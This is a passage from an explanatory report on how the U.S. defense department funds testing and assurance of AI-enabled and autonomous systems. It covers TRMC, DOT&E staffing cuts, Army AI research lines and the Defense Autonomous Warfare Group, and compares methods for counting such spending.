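This report has no public FY2027 amount for the project, and estimates based on the project's past share of the line vary too much to be useful. The FY2024 book forecast $44.3 million for the project in FY2027, or 17.7 percent of the $250.2 million the department then expected for the whole line. The same share of the actual request would be about $680 million. The project's FY2022 share of 4.5 percent would give about $174 million. If all the new money went to other kinds of testing, the project might still receive about $44 million, or 1.2 percent of the line.

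The actual figure could fall outside this range, because the department may have moved AI testing from TRMC to CDAO's Alpha-1 line or put much of the new money into AI test ranges. If project 097 still exists, its R-2A in the FY2027 book would replace this calculation with a single number.

### Test investment and developmental testing

TRMC's other relevant line, 0604940D8Z, pays for the Central Test and Evaluation Investment Program (CTEIP). This program turns test technology into equipment and software that the services can use. The Office of the Secretary of Defense names two CTEIP efforts that took up tools from project 097:

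- Autonomy, Integration, and Teaming, led by the Navy, used the project's methods for planning tests and finding software faults. It planned a demonstration on the collision avoidance system of the Triton, a large surveillance drone.
- Autonomous Systems Test Capability, led by the Army, used the same core technology.

These names are better search terms than "AI assurance" for tracing the work into 0604940D8Z. The two lines fund different stages, so adding their amounts for the same tool does not double-count money. But most CTEIP money goes to other kinds of testing, so its total would greatly overstate spending on AI.

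The developmental testing line, 0605804D8Z, mostly funds oversight. HigherGov's *Development Test and Evaluation* lists a FY2026 request of $37.4 million, compared with $18.7 million in actual funding for FY2014. The largest of the line's three projects helps major weapons programs plan their developmental tests and approves test plans. The other two cover cybersecurity testing and independent assessments of technical risk. HigherGov's summary does not mention AI.

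The line may still affect how the department tests AI. It pays for developmental testing policy and guidance, so it probably supported the research and engineering office's guide to testing AI-enabled systems. A guide costs little compared with a test range but can change what every program does. Ranking budget lines by amount would put this one near the bottom.

### DOT&E and AI-enabled systems

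The FY2026 requests below for the three lines in DOT&E's account come from HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation*, *Operational Test Activities and Analyses* and *Live Fire Test and Evaluation*.

| Line | What it pays for | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|
| 0605118OTE Operational Test and Evaluation | Independent oversight of operational tests | $133.5 million |
| 0605131OTE Live Fire Test and Evaluation | Oversight of tests of how vehicles and aircraft survive attack, and how lethal munitions are | $206.1 million |
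| 0605814OTE Operational Test Activities and Analyses | Test policy, processes and methods | $76.5 million |

The requests add up to $416.1 million, but the enacted amount for the whole account is $336.1 million. Congress may have cut the request, or HigherGov may have included money that the R-1 counts differently. Either way, the table is a better guide to each line's purpose than to the amount it received.

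About half of the requested money was for live fire testing, which has little to do with whether a classifier works. The oversight line can pay for reviewing an AI-enabled weapon's tests, but it also pays for reviewing the tests of many other systems. The methods line is the most likely to fund work on how to test AI, though its title mentions neither AI nor research.

DOT&E's work on AI consists mostly of guidance and reports. Its 2022 guidance on assured autonomy defined continual assurance, the idea behind the DARPA program. In December 2024 the department issued Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Such documents specify what evidence programs should produce, but the programs usually have to pay for it.

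The office also reports to Congress every year on the tests it oversees. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) summarizes that year's operational and live fire testing, so results for a system that uses AI are easiest to find by the name of the weapon. The report also covers gaps in test equipment. DOT&E wants larger and better connected open-air ranges that can handle unmanned systems, among other things, and intends to work with TRMC on test capabilities that the whole department can share. If DOT&E identifies a gap in drone testing, the money to fill it appears under TRMC.

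### The 2025 staff reduction

On May 27, 2025, the secretary of defense ordered DOT&E to reorganize and cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the stated aim was to remove functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. GAO also counted the office's authorized civilian positions before and after the reorganization.

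| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office regained 15 positions by January 2026 but still had only half as many as before the order. The cyber group recovered almost completely, while the land group had lost about three quarters of its positions. The land group probably covers many of the ground robots and small drones that use AI.

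DOT&E also shortened the list of programs it oversees, from 265 in FY2024 to 173 in FY2025. GAO attributes the change to several factors, so the staff cut does not account for all of it. Even with the shorter list, the office went from about three programs per authorized position before the cut to almost four in January 2026. This ratio is a rough measure because some positions are administrative and DOT&E also relies on contractors, mainly at the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses.

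The case for the reduction is that the services and the developmental testing office already test weapons, and another layer of review takes time. If DOT&E only repeated their work, removing the repetition would speed up fielding without losing evidence. The case against it is that DOT&E's review is meant to provide an independent check. A service that wants a new drone has a reason to accept an easy test, and a second office that checks the same data may find a problem even if its review looks redundant.

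Whether the cut harms AI testing depends largely on which programs the law requires DOT&E to oversee. GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of classified programs and those in the "middle tier", a faster route for prototyping and fielding weapons. If the office keeps only the functions that the law requires, these programs are the most likely to lose oversight. AI-enabled systems may well be common among them, because developers of such systems want to update software quickly. GAO also asked whether DOT&E has enough authority over its staffing to do what Congress expects, and whether the department should build its own store of digital test data instead of relying on the institute's.

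### A cut or a transfer

Congress provided $336.1 million for DOT&E in FY2026, only 3.6 percent less than the FY2025 actual, even though the staff had already shrunk. The FY2027 request is $223.8 million below the FY2026 amount, and the staff reduction explains little of that drop. The office lost 44 positions between May 2025 and January 2026. If each cost $250,000 a year, they would account for $11 million, or about 5 percent of the drop.

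The order to remove functions that the law does not require is not a full explanation either, because the law requires live fire oversight. HigherGov lists $206.1 million for that oversight in the FY2026 request, which is $93.7 million more than the FY2027 request for all of DOT&E. If the FY2026 figure is right, the department has either proposed a deep cut to required work or expects someone else to pay for it.

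TRMC is one possible destination. Its main budget line would grow by $2,160 million in the same year, almost ten times the amount that DOT&E would lose. Congress is also considering a larger role for the center. Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, lists a section in H.R. 8800 about a "test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs" for TRMC. A repository there could take over some of the data work that the Institute for Defense Analyses now does for DOT&E. These are reasons to look for a transfer, but they don't show that one happened.

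The R-1 should be enough to check the smaller destinations. If $50 million of DOT&E's work moved to the developmental testing line, that line would more than double. The same amount would be 1.3 percent of TRMC's request, too little to notice in the total, so a reader would need the R-2's explanation of changes and the project descriptions. DOT&E's justification book should also show where any transferred work went. The services could take on more of the cost of live fire tests, so their budgets are worth checking too.

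The effect on AI work depends on which of DOT&E's three budget lines shrank. A cut to live fire testing would barely affect research on how to test a classifier. Although 0605814OTE was the smallest of the three requests, a cut to it could affect guidance for every program that uses AI.

The FY2027 amount is still a request, and DOT&E has not yet lost the money under the current stopgap. Until Congress passes a full-year law and the justification books show what moved, a table can accurately list only a requested reduction of $223.8 million, with any transfer unconfirmed.

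## Assurance work inside the Army's AI lines and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

Offices that build or buy AI systems also pay for their own research and testing, outside the test organizations' budgets. Searching budget titles for AI is an unreliable way to find this work. The Army had three lines with "Artificial Intelligence" in their titles, but they paid mostly for using AI, and the FY2027 request has no money for any of them. The same search would miss the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which oversees the development of drones and other unmanned systems, because its name doesn't mention AI. DAWG's FY2027 request is $54.6 billion, and the department's public breakdown has no separate amount for testing.

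### What the Army's three lines paid for

The Army first put money into these three lines in FY2022. The amounts below come from the Department of War.

| Line | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Work closest to assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0601601A Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research | $9.9 million | $17.0 million | None | Attacks on AI systems and defenses against them; safety of human-AI interaction |
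| 0602180A Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies | $17.1 million | $13.7 million | None | A "Counter AI" project that began in FY2026 |
| 0603040A Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Advanced Technologies | $25.0 million | $37.5 million | None | None named for FY2025 |
| Total | $52.0 million | $68.2 million | None | |

A search of the R-1 for "machine learning" may miss even these three lines, because each title breaks between "Machine" and "Learning" in the table. None of the titles uses the abbreviation "AI".

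A central part of the basic research line was a hub at Carnegie Mellon University that brought together universities, companies and government. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research* lists four subjects for the hub, two of which include assurance work. Research on distributed AI, in which models train and run on many devices in the field, included ways to attack and defend those models. Research on human-AI interaction covered ways to make a model's output easier to interpret and to evaluate whether people can use it safely in high-stakes decisions. The other two subjects were large general-purpose models and the detection of objects in images.

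The Army requested $7.0 million for this line in FY2026, and Congress provided exactly $10 million more, which is more than half of the total. HigherGov's summary describes the request, so it doesn't explain what the extra money was for. Readers can check the tables that accompany the appropriations law to see whether any of it was for assurance.

The best match is in the applied research line, where the Army planned to start a project called "Counter AI App Research" (code DM7) in FY2026, according to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*. The project's aims were mechanisms for trusted AI and protection against adversarial threats, though its title could suggest research on defeating an enemy's AI. For the drone with the vehicle classifier, that could mean a way to detect tampering with its training pictures. The line's other projects included predicting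 when vehicles need maintenance, matching soldiers to jobs and helping intelligence analysts. HigherGov gives no amounts for individual projects.

The third line was the largest, with 55 percent of the FY2026 money. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Advanced Technologies* lists four projects for FY2025: intelligence analysis, target recognition by teams of sensors, predictive maintenance and a shared platform for developing AI. Some of that work must have involved testing, since developing a target recognition system requires measuring its errors, but none of the projects was about testing methods. The Army may have added an assurance project for FY2026, as it did in the applied research line.

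If the third line had no assurance project in FY2026, assurance funding across the three lines was at most $30.8 million that year. The true amount was probably much lower, because the other two lines also paid for a lot of ordinary AI development.

### Whether the Army's work ended or moved

The Army could have ended the work or moved it to other lines, and the evidence is mixed.

One reason to think that some of it ended is that the Army proposed cutting all its early research, known as science and technology, by 30 percent, from $4.2 billion in FY2026, including reconciliation money, to $2.9 billion in FY2027. In March 2024 the Army still planned to continue at least one of the three lines. It forecast $17.4 million for the advanced technology line in FY2027, so it decided to drop that line later.

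However, the Army was still looking for this kind of research shortly before the request came out. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026) reported in March that the service wanted industry's help with AI assurance, including certification, explainability, and protection against corrupted training data and manipulated inputs. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, which managed the applied research line and coordinated the basic research, also has an open call for proposals. The U.S. Army's *Broad Agency Announcement for Basic, Applied, and Advanced Scientific Research* (2024) runs until May 2029 and covers the same three stages of research as the three lines. Neither document establishes which budget line would fund the work.

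Several other Army lines would grow by enough to absorb the work. Funding for advanced technology to counter small drones (0603135A) would rise from $7.8 million to $156.5 million, and funding for advanced electronic warfare technology (0603275A) would rise from $85.9 million to $156.3 million. Target recognition would fit in either line, but the increases show only that there was room for it.

HigherGov traces part of the Army line "Electronic Warfare Cyber Advanced Technology" (0603276A) to an older cyber line, 0603457A. In that recent transfer, the project "Autonomous Cyber Advanced Technology" kept its title, but its code changed from 6CY to A80. In DARPA's FY2020 book, by contrast, codes stayed the same and titles changed. The Counter AI project's code may also have changed in the Army's FY2027 justification book, so a search for it should include "Counter AI" as well as DM7.

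The cyber project is also relevant work outside the AI-named lines, so a title search for AI would miss it. It develops defenses against attackers who use AI to evade detection and deceive automated network defenses. If those defenses use machine learning themselves, the work counts as robustness research. The line has $15.3 million in both the FY2026 enacted budget and the FY2027 request.

A chart based on titles would show the Army's AI research falling from $68.2 million to zero. Until someone checks the FY2027 justification book, the accurate entry is "no request under these numbers, transfer unconfirmed". Some activity may continue with leftover FY2026 money whether or not the work was transferred.

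### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones as a counter to China, then dissolved it in late 2025 and moved its work into DAWG. Defense One's opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes Replicator's difficulties to stalled progress, unsteady funding and the lack of a permanent home.

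The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is meant to unify the department's efforts to mass-produce unmanned systems quickly, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose. Its budget line is 0604539D8Z, and the D8Z suffix means that its exhibits belong in the justification book of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Readers might look in Special Operations Command's budget instead, because DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported that the department had moved Replicator to that command. The line number is a safer search term than the group's name, since Bloomberg has called the organization a "Working Group".

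The line had $225.9 million for FY2026. DroneXL described the group at that stage as a "test-and-evaluation office". If that is right, much of the FY2026 money may have paid for testing, but a news site's label is weak evidence, and tests of a drone's range or radio would not count as AI assurance. Replicator had trouble with its tests, and according to DroneXL, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed a string of failures in September 2025.

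For FY2027 the department requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Trimble gives that total in *Debrief*. Other articles give a figure closer to $54 billion because they count only the $53.6 billion in mandatory money, which depends on a separate law, and leave out the $1.0 billion in discretionary money.

The comparison with FY2026 is also uneven because the $53.6 billion is a "multi-year investment", according to the Department of War's briefing slides, *FY2027 Budget Request*. Spread over four years, it would average $13.4 billion a year, still about 60 times the FY2026 amount.

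### Testing within the $53.6 billion

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into five parts under the heading "Drone Dominance". That section does not name DAWG, so a search for the group's name would miss the money.

| Part | FY2027 mandatory request | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial demand | $16.9 billion | Unmanned systems for use in the air, at sea, under water and on land |
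| Defense against unmanned systems | $14.4 billion | Interceptors and other protection at more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Sites, containers and transport to supply autonomous systems in wartime |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software and controls that let autonomous systems work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Personnel, exercises, system integration and upkeep |

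The only mention of testing is under collaborative autonomy, which is to support "parallel development and test activities" for interfaces, mission control and software that turns a commander's intent into tasks. The department plans to exercise this software against real systems and keep improving it with feedback from operations. That could produce good evidence about how the systems behave, but the overview gives one amount for development and testing together. None of the descriptions of the five parts includes the words "safety", "verification" or "assurance".

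By contrast, the same document lists "rigorous, realistic testing and evaluation of all system components" among the aims of the Golden Dome missile defense program, so the department does mention testing in this kind of summary when it treats testing as a goal. The drone section doesn't mention testing, but that doesn't mean the group won't test its weapons. Neither section gives an amount for testing.

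A search of the overview for "artificial intelligence" finds $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure and two smaller AI efforts. It misses the money for drones, where an untested AI system could do the most direct harm, because the description of that money refers to "autonomous systems" and never to AI.

If even 1 percent of the collaborative autonomy request went to testing, that would be $45 million, more than the $33.2 million documented for DARPA's Assured Autonomy program over two years. But there is no evidence of what the share actually is, so a total of AI assurance spending should not include a guess.

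Any separate amount for testing would appear in the group's R-2 and R-2A exhibits, which should also describe the $1.0 billion of discretionary money that the overview leaves out.

The department requested the $53.6 billion in the research account, although most of it is not for research. Budget activity 6.4 is the only one with a mandatory request large enough to hold the full amount in a single entry, so the group probably accounts for more than half of the $103.8 billion requested for prototypes. Much of the group's money would buy, supply and protect drones.

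### Why testing disappears inside a weapons program

Suppose the drone program makes 100 test flights at $20,000 each, for a total of $2 million. The classifier runs on every flight, but the program needs 70 of them to check the engine, radio and airframe. Testers add the other 30, at dusk and in fog, to find out where the classifier fails. The cost of testing the AI could be $600,000 for the added flights, or the full $2 million because every flight produces evidence about the classifier. The exhibit would probably have one entry for flight tests, which wouldn't show how much was spent on testing the AI.

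Other testing costs do not appear in that entry. The classifier's developer tests each new version but charges the government for the software as a whole, so the cost of testing appears under product development. If the Pentagon buys a finished drone, the price includes the manufacturer's earlier tests. This matters for DAWG, whose largest planned expense is buying unmanned systems.

Other organizations cover still more of the cost. The range and its staff may have their own budget line, and soldiers who fly the drone in a trial are paid from a personnel account. The department's developmental testing office, DTE&A, sponsors a project that collects lessons on testing autonomous systems and directly supports specific autonomy programs. A program that uses this help gets better tests without increasing its own budget.

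GovWin, a company that analyzes government contracting, counted $20.9 billion for AI-related programs in the FY2025 request in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*. That total overstates AI spending because it includes the full amount for each program even if AI was only a part of it. The Army's three AI-named lines had $52.0 million that year, about a quarter of 1 percent of GovWin's count, but a title search misses some AI work. Neither method separates testing from other work.

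Congress has sometimes asked for this information outside the budget exhibits. Instructions that the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) published in a statement accompanying the FY2022 defense appropriations required officials to certify that the next budget request fully funded the acquisition strategies of a group of weapons programs, including their test strategies. DOT&E had to tell the defense committees whether the planned tests were appropriate and assess the risks. An overall certification can establish that a program has enough money for its tests, but not how much of that money is for testing AI.

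### What Congress has done with the request

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed either of the two laws that DAWG's request depends on. The group's funding under the stopgap can be roughly estimated from its FY2026 amount, which was 0.4 percent of the department's FY2027 request for it.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's plan to shift nearly $69 billion of mandatory requests into regular appropriations probably doesn't include all of DAWG's money, at least not in the research account. The committee's bill has $203 billion for research, development and testing, including $116.7 billion for the Army, Navy and Air Force. If DAWG got $53.6 billion of the remaining $86.3 billion, only $32.7 billion would be left for the Space Force and the other defense agencies, which requested $94.1 billion in discretionary research money. The committee could still have put some of DAWG's money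 in the procurement accounts.

Bloomberg, as quoted by DroneXL, called the increase the largest in one year for any defense program or office and expected particular scrutiny from Congress. Questions about cost would not necessarily lead to questions about testing. Any instructions to DAWG to submit a test plan or report its testing costs separately would most likely appear in the committee reports and explanatory statements that accompany the defense bills. Those documents are worth searching for "autonomous" and "test strategy" as well as for the group's name.

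## What the cases have in common and what total they support

Assured Autonomy has published amounts for three years, none above $26 million. The $54.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) has no separate amount for testing. The other cases fall between these two, and comparing them helps show which could count toward a total.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Budget activity | Named effort and amounts | Line number | What the money buys |
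|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | 6.2 | Named, with yearly amounts | Old line, no money after FY2025 | Research |
| GARD (DARPA) | Probably 6.1 | Named, amount for FY2024 only | Old line, no money after FY2025 | Research |
| Current DARPA programs | 6.1 and 6.2, inferred | Named, contract amounts for SABER only | New in FY2026 | Research |
| CDAO testing tools | 6.5 | Named for FY2025, no separate amounts | Same numbers, but most money changed lines in FY2026 | Software tools, some research |
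| TRMC autonomy and AI project | 6.3 | Own R-2A, amounts for FY2022 to FY2024 | Unchanged since at least FY2014 | Research and equipment |
| Developmental testing office | 6.6 | No AI effort named | Unchanged since at least FY2014 | Oversight |
| DOT&E | 6.6 | No AI effort named | One line may be moving | Oversight, some research |
| Army AI lines | 6.1 to 6.3 | Counter AI project named, no amount | No request for FY2027 | Research, mostly on using AI |
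| DAWG | 6.4 | None | First money in FY2026 | Mostly equipment |

Small research programs are the easiest to find because DARPA describes its work program by program. Larger budget lines fund AI assurance as part of a broader job, such as providing AI services or buying drones, and their published amounts cover the whole job.

The Test Resource Management Center's autonomy and AI project is the only case with its own exhibit, amounts for several years and a line number that hasn't changed. That makes it the best starting point for following AI assurance spending over time, although it also pays for computing equipment.

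A line number can also change only in its suffix. For FY2027, the Department of War requests $9.0 million for a new line, "Live Fire Testing" (0605131D8Z), which has the same number before the suffix as DOT&E's live fire line (0605131OTE). This is direct evidence that some of DOT&E's work is moving to another office, but the amount is only 4 percent of the $223.8 million that DOT&E would lose.

### Counting by line title

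Adding up every line in the R-1 whose title contains certain words can give a total that is much too high or much too low, though it is the quickest method.

The CDAO and Army lines with "Artificial Intelligence" in their titles had $401.6 million in FY2025 actuals and $82.3 million in FY2026, including reconciliation money. The FY2027 request is $11.2 million. The decline is misleading because this title search misses Alpha-1, which grew over the same period.

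Title searches also pick up unrelated work. The Department of War's FY2027 request includes a combined $226.9 million for the navigation and microelectronics entries with "Assured" in their titles, almost five times the latest published amount for TRMC's AI project. A search for "Testing and Evaluation" finds a $34.4 million line for research on military enlistment, almost as large as the $35.1 million line for developmental testing.

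Titles are still useful for locating a known line, but not for adding up a subject.

### Counting by keyword

A better method is to search the descriptions in the R-2 and R-2A exhibits. The person counting has to choose the search terms and decide how much money to count for each match, which could be the cost of the named effort, of the project that contains it, or of the whole program element.

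DARPA's old line 0602303E shows how much the second choice matters. The table applies several rules to its FY2019 request of $395.3 million.

| Rule | What it counts | FY2019 request |
|---|---|---|
| Line title contains "assurance" | Nothing | $0 |
| Project description contains "assurance", full project cost | The cybersecurity project and the project with Assured Autonomy | $339.5 million |
| Reading by hand, strict definition | Assured Autonomy | $18.0 million |
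| Reading by hand, broad definition | Assured Autonomy, Explainable AI and the program on protecting radio systems | $49.0 million |

The keyword count is almost 19 times the strict count because it includes a large cybersecurity project and all the other work in the same project as Assured Autonomy. Counting only the named efforts that match would be more accurate, but it would still miss work described in different terms.

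Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) ran into the same problem on a much larger scale in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They compiled long lists of terms for autonomy and AI and searched for them in the FY2020 justification books of the military services and DARPA. The search covered 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 "components", their word for the named efforts within projects.

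Counting the Air Force's full University Research Initiatives line because its only project matched an AI keyword would wrongly add $1.15 billion for FY2018 to FY2024. None of the project's six components matched. AI was one item in a list of possible research topics, along with subjects such as nanotechnology and sensor networks.

Keywords can also reflect what is fashionable. Konaev and colleagues warn that program managers may mention AI in descriptions of work that uses little of it. In *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, written for Bloomberg Government, Cornillie noted how fast the number of AI-related programs had risen since FY2019 and asked whether agencies were exaggerating their AI work to improve their chances of funding.

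Assurance is harder to count this way than AI. Konaev and colleagues decided not to publish a count or dollar amount for AI safety and security research, because words such as "robust", "resilient" and "safety" are common in military writing and would bring in too much unrelated work. A narrower list of search terms would miss relevant programs, as the searches for Assured Autonomy and GARD showed.

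### Reading and coding by hand

The remaining method is to read each description, decide whether it fits a written definition, and record the amount. This can find relevant efforts whatever words the agency used, and it can exclude a cybersecurity program that only mentions assurance.

Konaev and colleagues read the descriptions that their keywords had found and listed seven DARPA programs relevant to safe and secure AI in basic research, including GARD, and three in applied research, including Assured Autonomy. DARPA had two basic research lines, and one was for medical science, so GARD's money almost certainly came from the other, 0601101E "Defense Research Sciences".

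The list also shows the main weakness of reading by hand, which is that the result depends on how the reader defines AI assurance. It includes Learning with Less Labels, whose name suggests training AI with less data. That may be useful for safety, but it isn't AI assurance. Only Assured Autonomy and GARD clearly qualify, and Explainable AI is arguable. One careful reader could therefore count two programs in the same book where another counts ten.

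Closer reading also doesn't help divide the cost of mixed work, such as flights that test a drone's engine and its classifier together. A reader can only give a range, from the cost of the flights added for the classifier to the cost of all the flights.

A practical approach is to find candidates with a broad keyword search and then have two people code them separately. They should write down the definition before starting and record partial matches in a separate column. Publishing the list of efforts along with the total would let others apply a different definition without starting again.

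### A ceiling for FY2027

The R-1 can give an upper limit on AI assurance funding within a chosen set of lines, but not a total for AI assurance. The table covers TRMC's main research line, CDAO's Alpha-1 and demonstration lines, the developmental testing line, and DOT&E's whole appropriation. The amounts come from the Department of War, and the FY2026 column includes reconciliation money.

| Line or account | FY2025 actual | FY2026 total | FY2027 request | Share of FY2027 sum |
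|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0603941D8Z Test & Evaluation Science & Technology | $304.6 million | $1,674.1 million | $3,834.1 million | 70.2% |
| 0604133D8Z Alpha-1 Development Activities | $48.5 million | $645.9 million | $1,469.8 million | 26.9% |
| 0604123D8Z CDAO demonstration and validation | $330.3 million | $14.1 million | $11.2 million | 0.2% |
| 0605804D8Z Development Test and Evaluation | $36.2 million | $37.0 million | $35.1 million | 0.6% |
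| Operational Test and Evaluation appropriation | $348.7 million | $336.1 million | $112.4 million | 2.1% |
| Sum | $1,068.3 million | $2,707.1 million | $5,462.6 million | 100% |

The five entries total $5.46 billion for FY2027. If Congress granted the request exactly, they could provide at most that much for AI assurance work. The true amount must be far lower, since the same money also pays for hypersonic test facilities, AI services and reviews of ordinary weapons.

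Some parts of the request are less likely than others to become law. Without Alpha-1's $500 million in mandatory money, the ceiling would be $4.96 billion. The request for TRMC's line is all discretionary, but that line received $713.0 million of reconciliation money in FY2026, so part of its earlier growth came from a one-time law.

The ceiling has risen fivefold since FY2025, but almost all of the increase is in the TRMC and Alpha-1 lines, whose growth is weak evidence of any change in assurance funding.

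The ceiling also covers only these five entries. Adding DARPA's science and technology lines would raise it to $10.4 billion, and adding DAWG would raise it to $65.0 billion. Even that would leave out the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, classified programs, and TRMC's Central Test and Evaluation Investment Program, which has a request of $1.15 billion. A higher ceiling is more likely to cover all the relevant work, but it is less useful as an estimate of that work's funding.

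### The amounts that name assurance work

The opposite approach is to add up only named efforts that fit the definition and have a published amount. The earlier cases include four such efforts.

| Named effort | Published amounts | Sum | Part of the five-line ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | $15.7 million (FY2018 actual), $17.5 million (FY2019 enacted), $25.6 million (FY2020 request) | $58.8 million | No |
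| TRMC autonomy and AI project | $21.0 million (FY2022 actual), $99.0 million (FY2023 enacted), $47.4 million (FY2024 request) | $167.4 million | Yes |
| GARD | $10.0 million (FY2024 request) | $10.0 million | No |
| SABER | $8.6 million (two contracts awarded in FY2026) | $8.6 million | No |
| Total | | $244.8 million | |

This total covers nine fiscal years, several of which have no amount, and mixes different kinds of figures. Leaving out the requests reduces it to $161.8 million. The $9.96 million contract that HRL Laboratories won under Assured Autonomy is not a separate entry, because DARPA presumably paid for it from the program's budget. SABER's contracts are in the table only because the program has no published budget amount, so they should be removed once a budget amount is published.

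None of the $244.8 million is for FY2027, so the documented floor for that year is zero. This means only that the amounts are missing. The closest substitute is the department's old forecast of $44.3 million for TRMC's project, 0.8 percent of the ceiling.

Several things explain the gap between tens of millions and $5.46 billion:

- Most of the money in the five entries pays for other things. In FY2023, TRMC's autonomy and AI project received about 10 percent of its line even after Congress had quadrupled the project's budget.
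- Some assurance work has no amount of its own. CDAO's FY2025 work on testing tools and assurance cases was part of a larger project, and published summaries don't divide the money.
- The floor and the ceiling cover different places. Three of the four named efforts belong to DARPA, which is outside the five entries.
- The ceiling uses line totals from the R-1 instead of R-2A amounts for named efforts.

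The last problem is the easiest to fix. TRMC's line and Alpha-1 account for 97 percent of the ceiling, so the R-2A exhibits for those two lines would replace most of it with amounts for individual projects. The result would still be a range, because some projects mix assurance with other work, but a much narrower one than zero to $5.46 billion.

Until then, neither end of the range is a good estimate of what the Pentagon spends on AI assurance. The midpoint, about $2.7 billion, is no better, because nothing suggests that the true amount is equally likely to be above or below it.

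### Published counts of defense AI spending

Published counts of all defense AI spending show how much the method can change the answer. The table gives four figures for FY2020.

| Count | What it includes | FY2020 amount |
|---|---|---|
| The department's own figure, as reported by Konaev and colleagues | The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Project Maven | $0.9 billion |
| Konaev and colleagues, by program element | Full cost of science and technology lines whose descriptions match AI keywords | $2.0 billion |
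| Cornillie | AI-related activities, including development beyond the science and technology stage | About $4 billion |
| Konaev and colleagues, maximum | The matching lines, plus matching projects and components in other lines | $4.1 billion |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest. The two highest match only by coincidence. Konaev and colleagues note that Cornillie used fewer keywords but also counted budget activities 6.4 to 6.7, which their own study left out.

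Errors can also cancel out in a total. Konaev and colleagues found about $5.9 billion for AI for FY2018 to FY2020 combined, whether they added up matching components or matching program elements, but the two methods divide the money differently by stage of research. Basic research gets $1.7 billion by component and $3.2 billion by program element, while advanced technology development gets $1.3 billion and $0.2 billion. Their maximum for the three years is $11.6 billion.

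The researchers said they were moderately confident in these estimates and advised readers to treat them more as a guide to priorities than as exact sums. They counted autonomy separately, at $15.5 billion by component over the three years. Adding that to the AI total would count many efforts twice, because 198 of the 287 AI components were also in the autonomy count.

Konaev and colleagues concluded that most of the hundreds of autonomy and AI programs they reviewed did not mention safety. Only 11 of the 287 AI components had descriptions containing the word "trust". The researchers acknowledged that this is stronger evidence about the descriptions than about the work. A program manager writing a short paragraph may describe what a system will do and leave out how the team will test it.

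The study also left out two of the most relevant budget books: the Office of the Secretary of Defense's, which contains TRMC's AI testing project, and the Defense Information Systems Agency's, which contained the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Its finding that DARPA led research on safe and secure AI therefore applies only to the organizations it examined.

More recent counts are larger and broader. GovWin counted $20.9 billion for AI-related programs in the FY2025 request, including $19.8 billion in the research account. The total was almost the same as for FY2024 and $2.4 billion below the FY2023 enacted amount. The FY2025 total is about five times Cornillie's figure for FY2020, but the comparison is a poor measure of growth because GovWin uses a full-cost method.

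The department's own figures for FY2027 are higher still. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and for connecting sensors and weapons across the services. Its main items are:

- $46.0 billion over several years for computing infrastructure, all of it mandatory money
- $6.8 billion for putting AI into platforms, systems and daily work
- $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, two command-and-control systems
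- $2.2 billion for research and development on AI itself

Research is less than 4 percent of the headline figure. The $2.2 billion is also less than half of the five-line ceiling, another sign that most of the money in those five lines goes to things the department doesn't classify as AI research.

The Department of War separately lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, which is easy to confuse with DAWG's $54.6 billion. Both figures include $39.2 billion of the "Drone Dominance" money, so adding them would count it twice. The $54.0 billion also includes $14.8 billion for other autonomous systems, but leaves out the $14.4 billion in DAWG's request for defense against enemy drones.

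Neither list has an item for testing or assurance. Of these counts, Konaev and colleagues' comes closest to isolating that work, but it lists programs without giving amounts.

### The department's AI inventory

Congress tried to get a better count from the department. In a statement accompanying the FY2021 appropriations law, it ordered the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to produce an inventory of all AI activities within 120 days. The inventory had to include each program's appropriation, project and line number, and current and planned funding.

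The center delivered the first version of the inventory in April 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit report published in March 2022, found that the inventory covered 685 project and line-item accounts that included AI work. The inventory had no overall funding total because AI is not a separate line in the budget documents. For the same reason, the center couldn't identify which projects were related or addressed similar problems.

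The inventory also left out classified work and activities paid for from operation and maintenance accounts. The center explained that it had not fully converted the budget documents for those activities into searchable data and could not estimate how many activities were missing. The format of the budget exhibits limited even the people responsible for the department's AI work.

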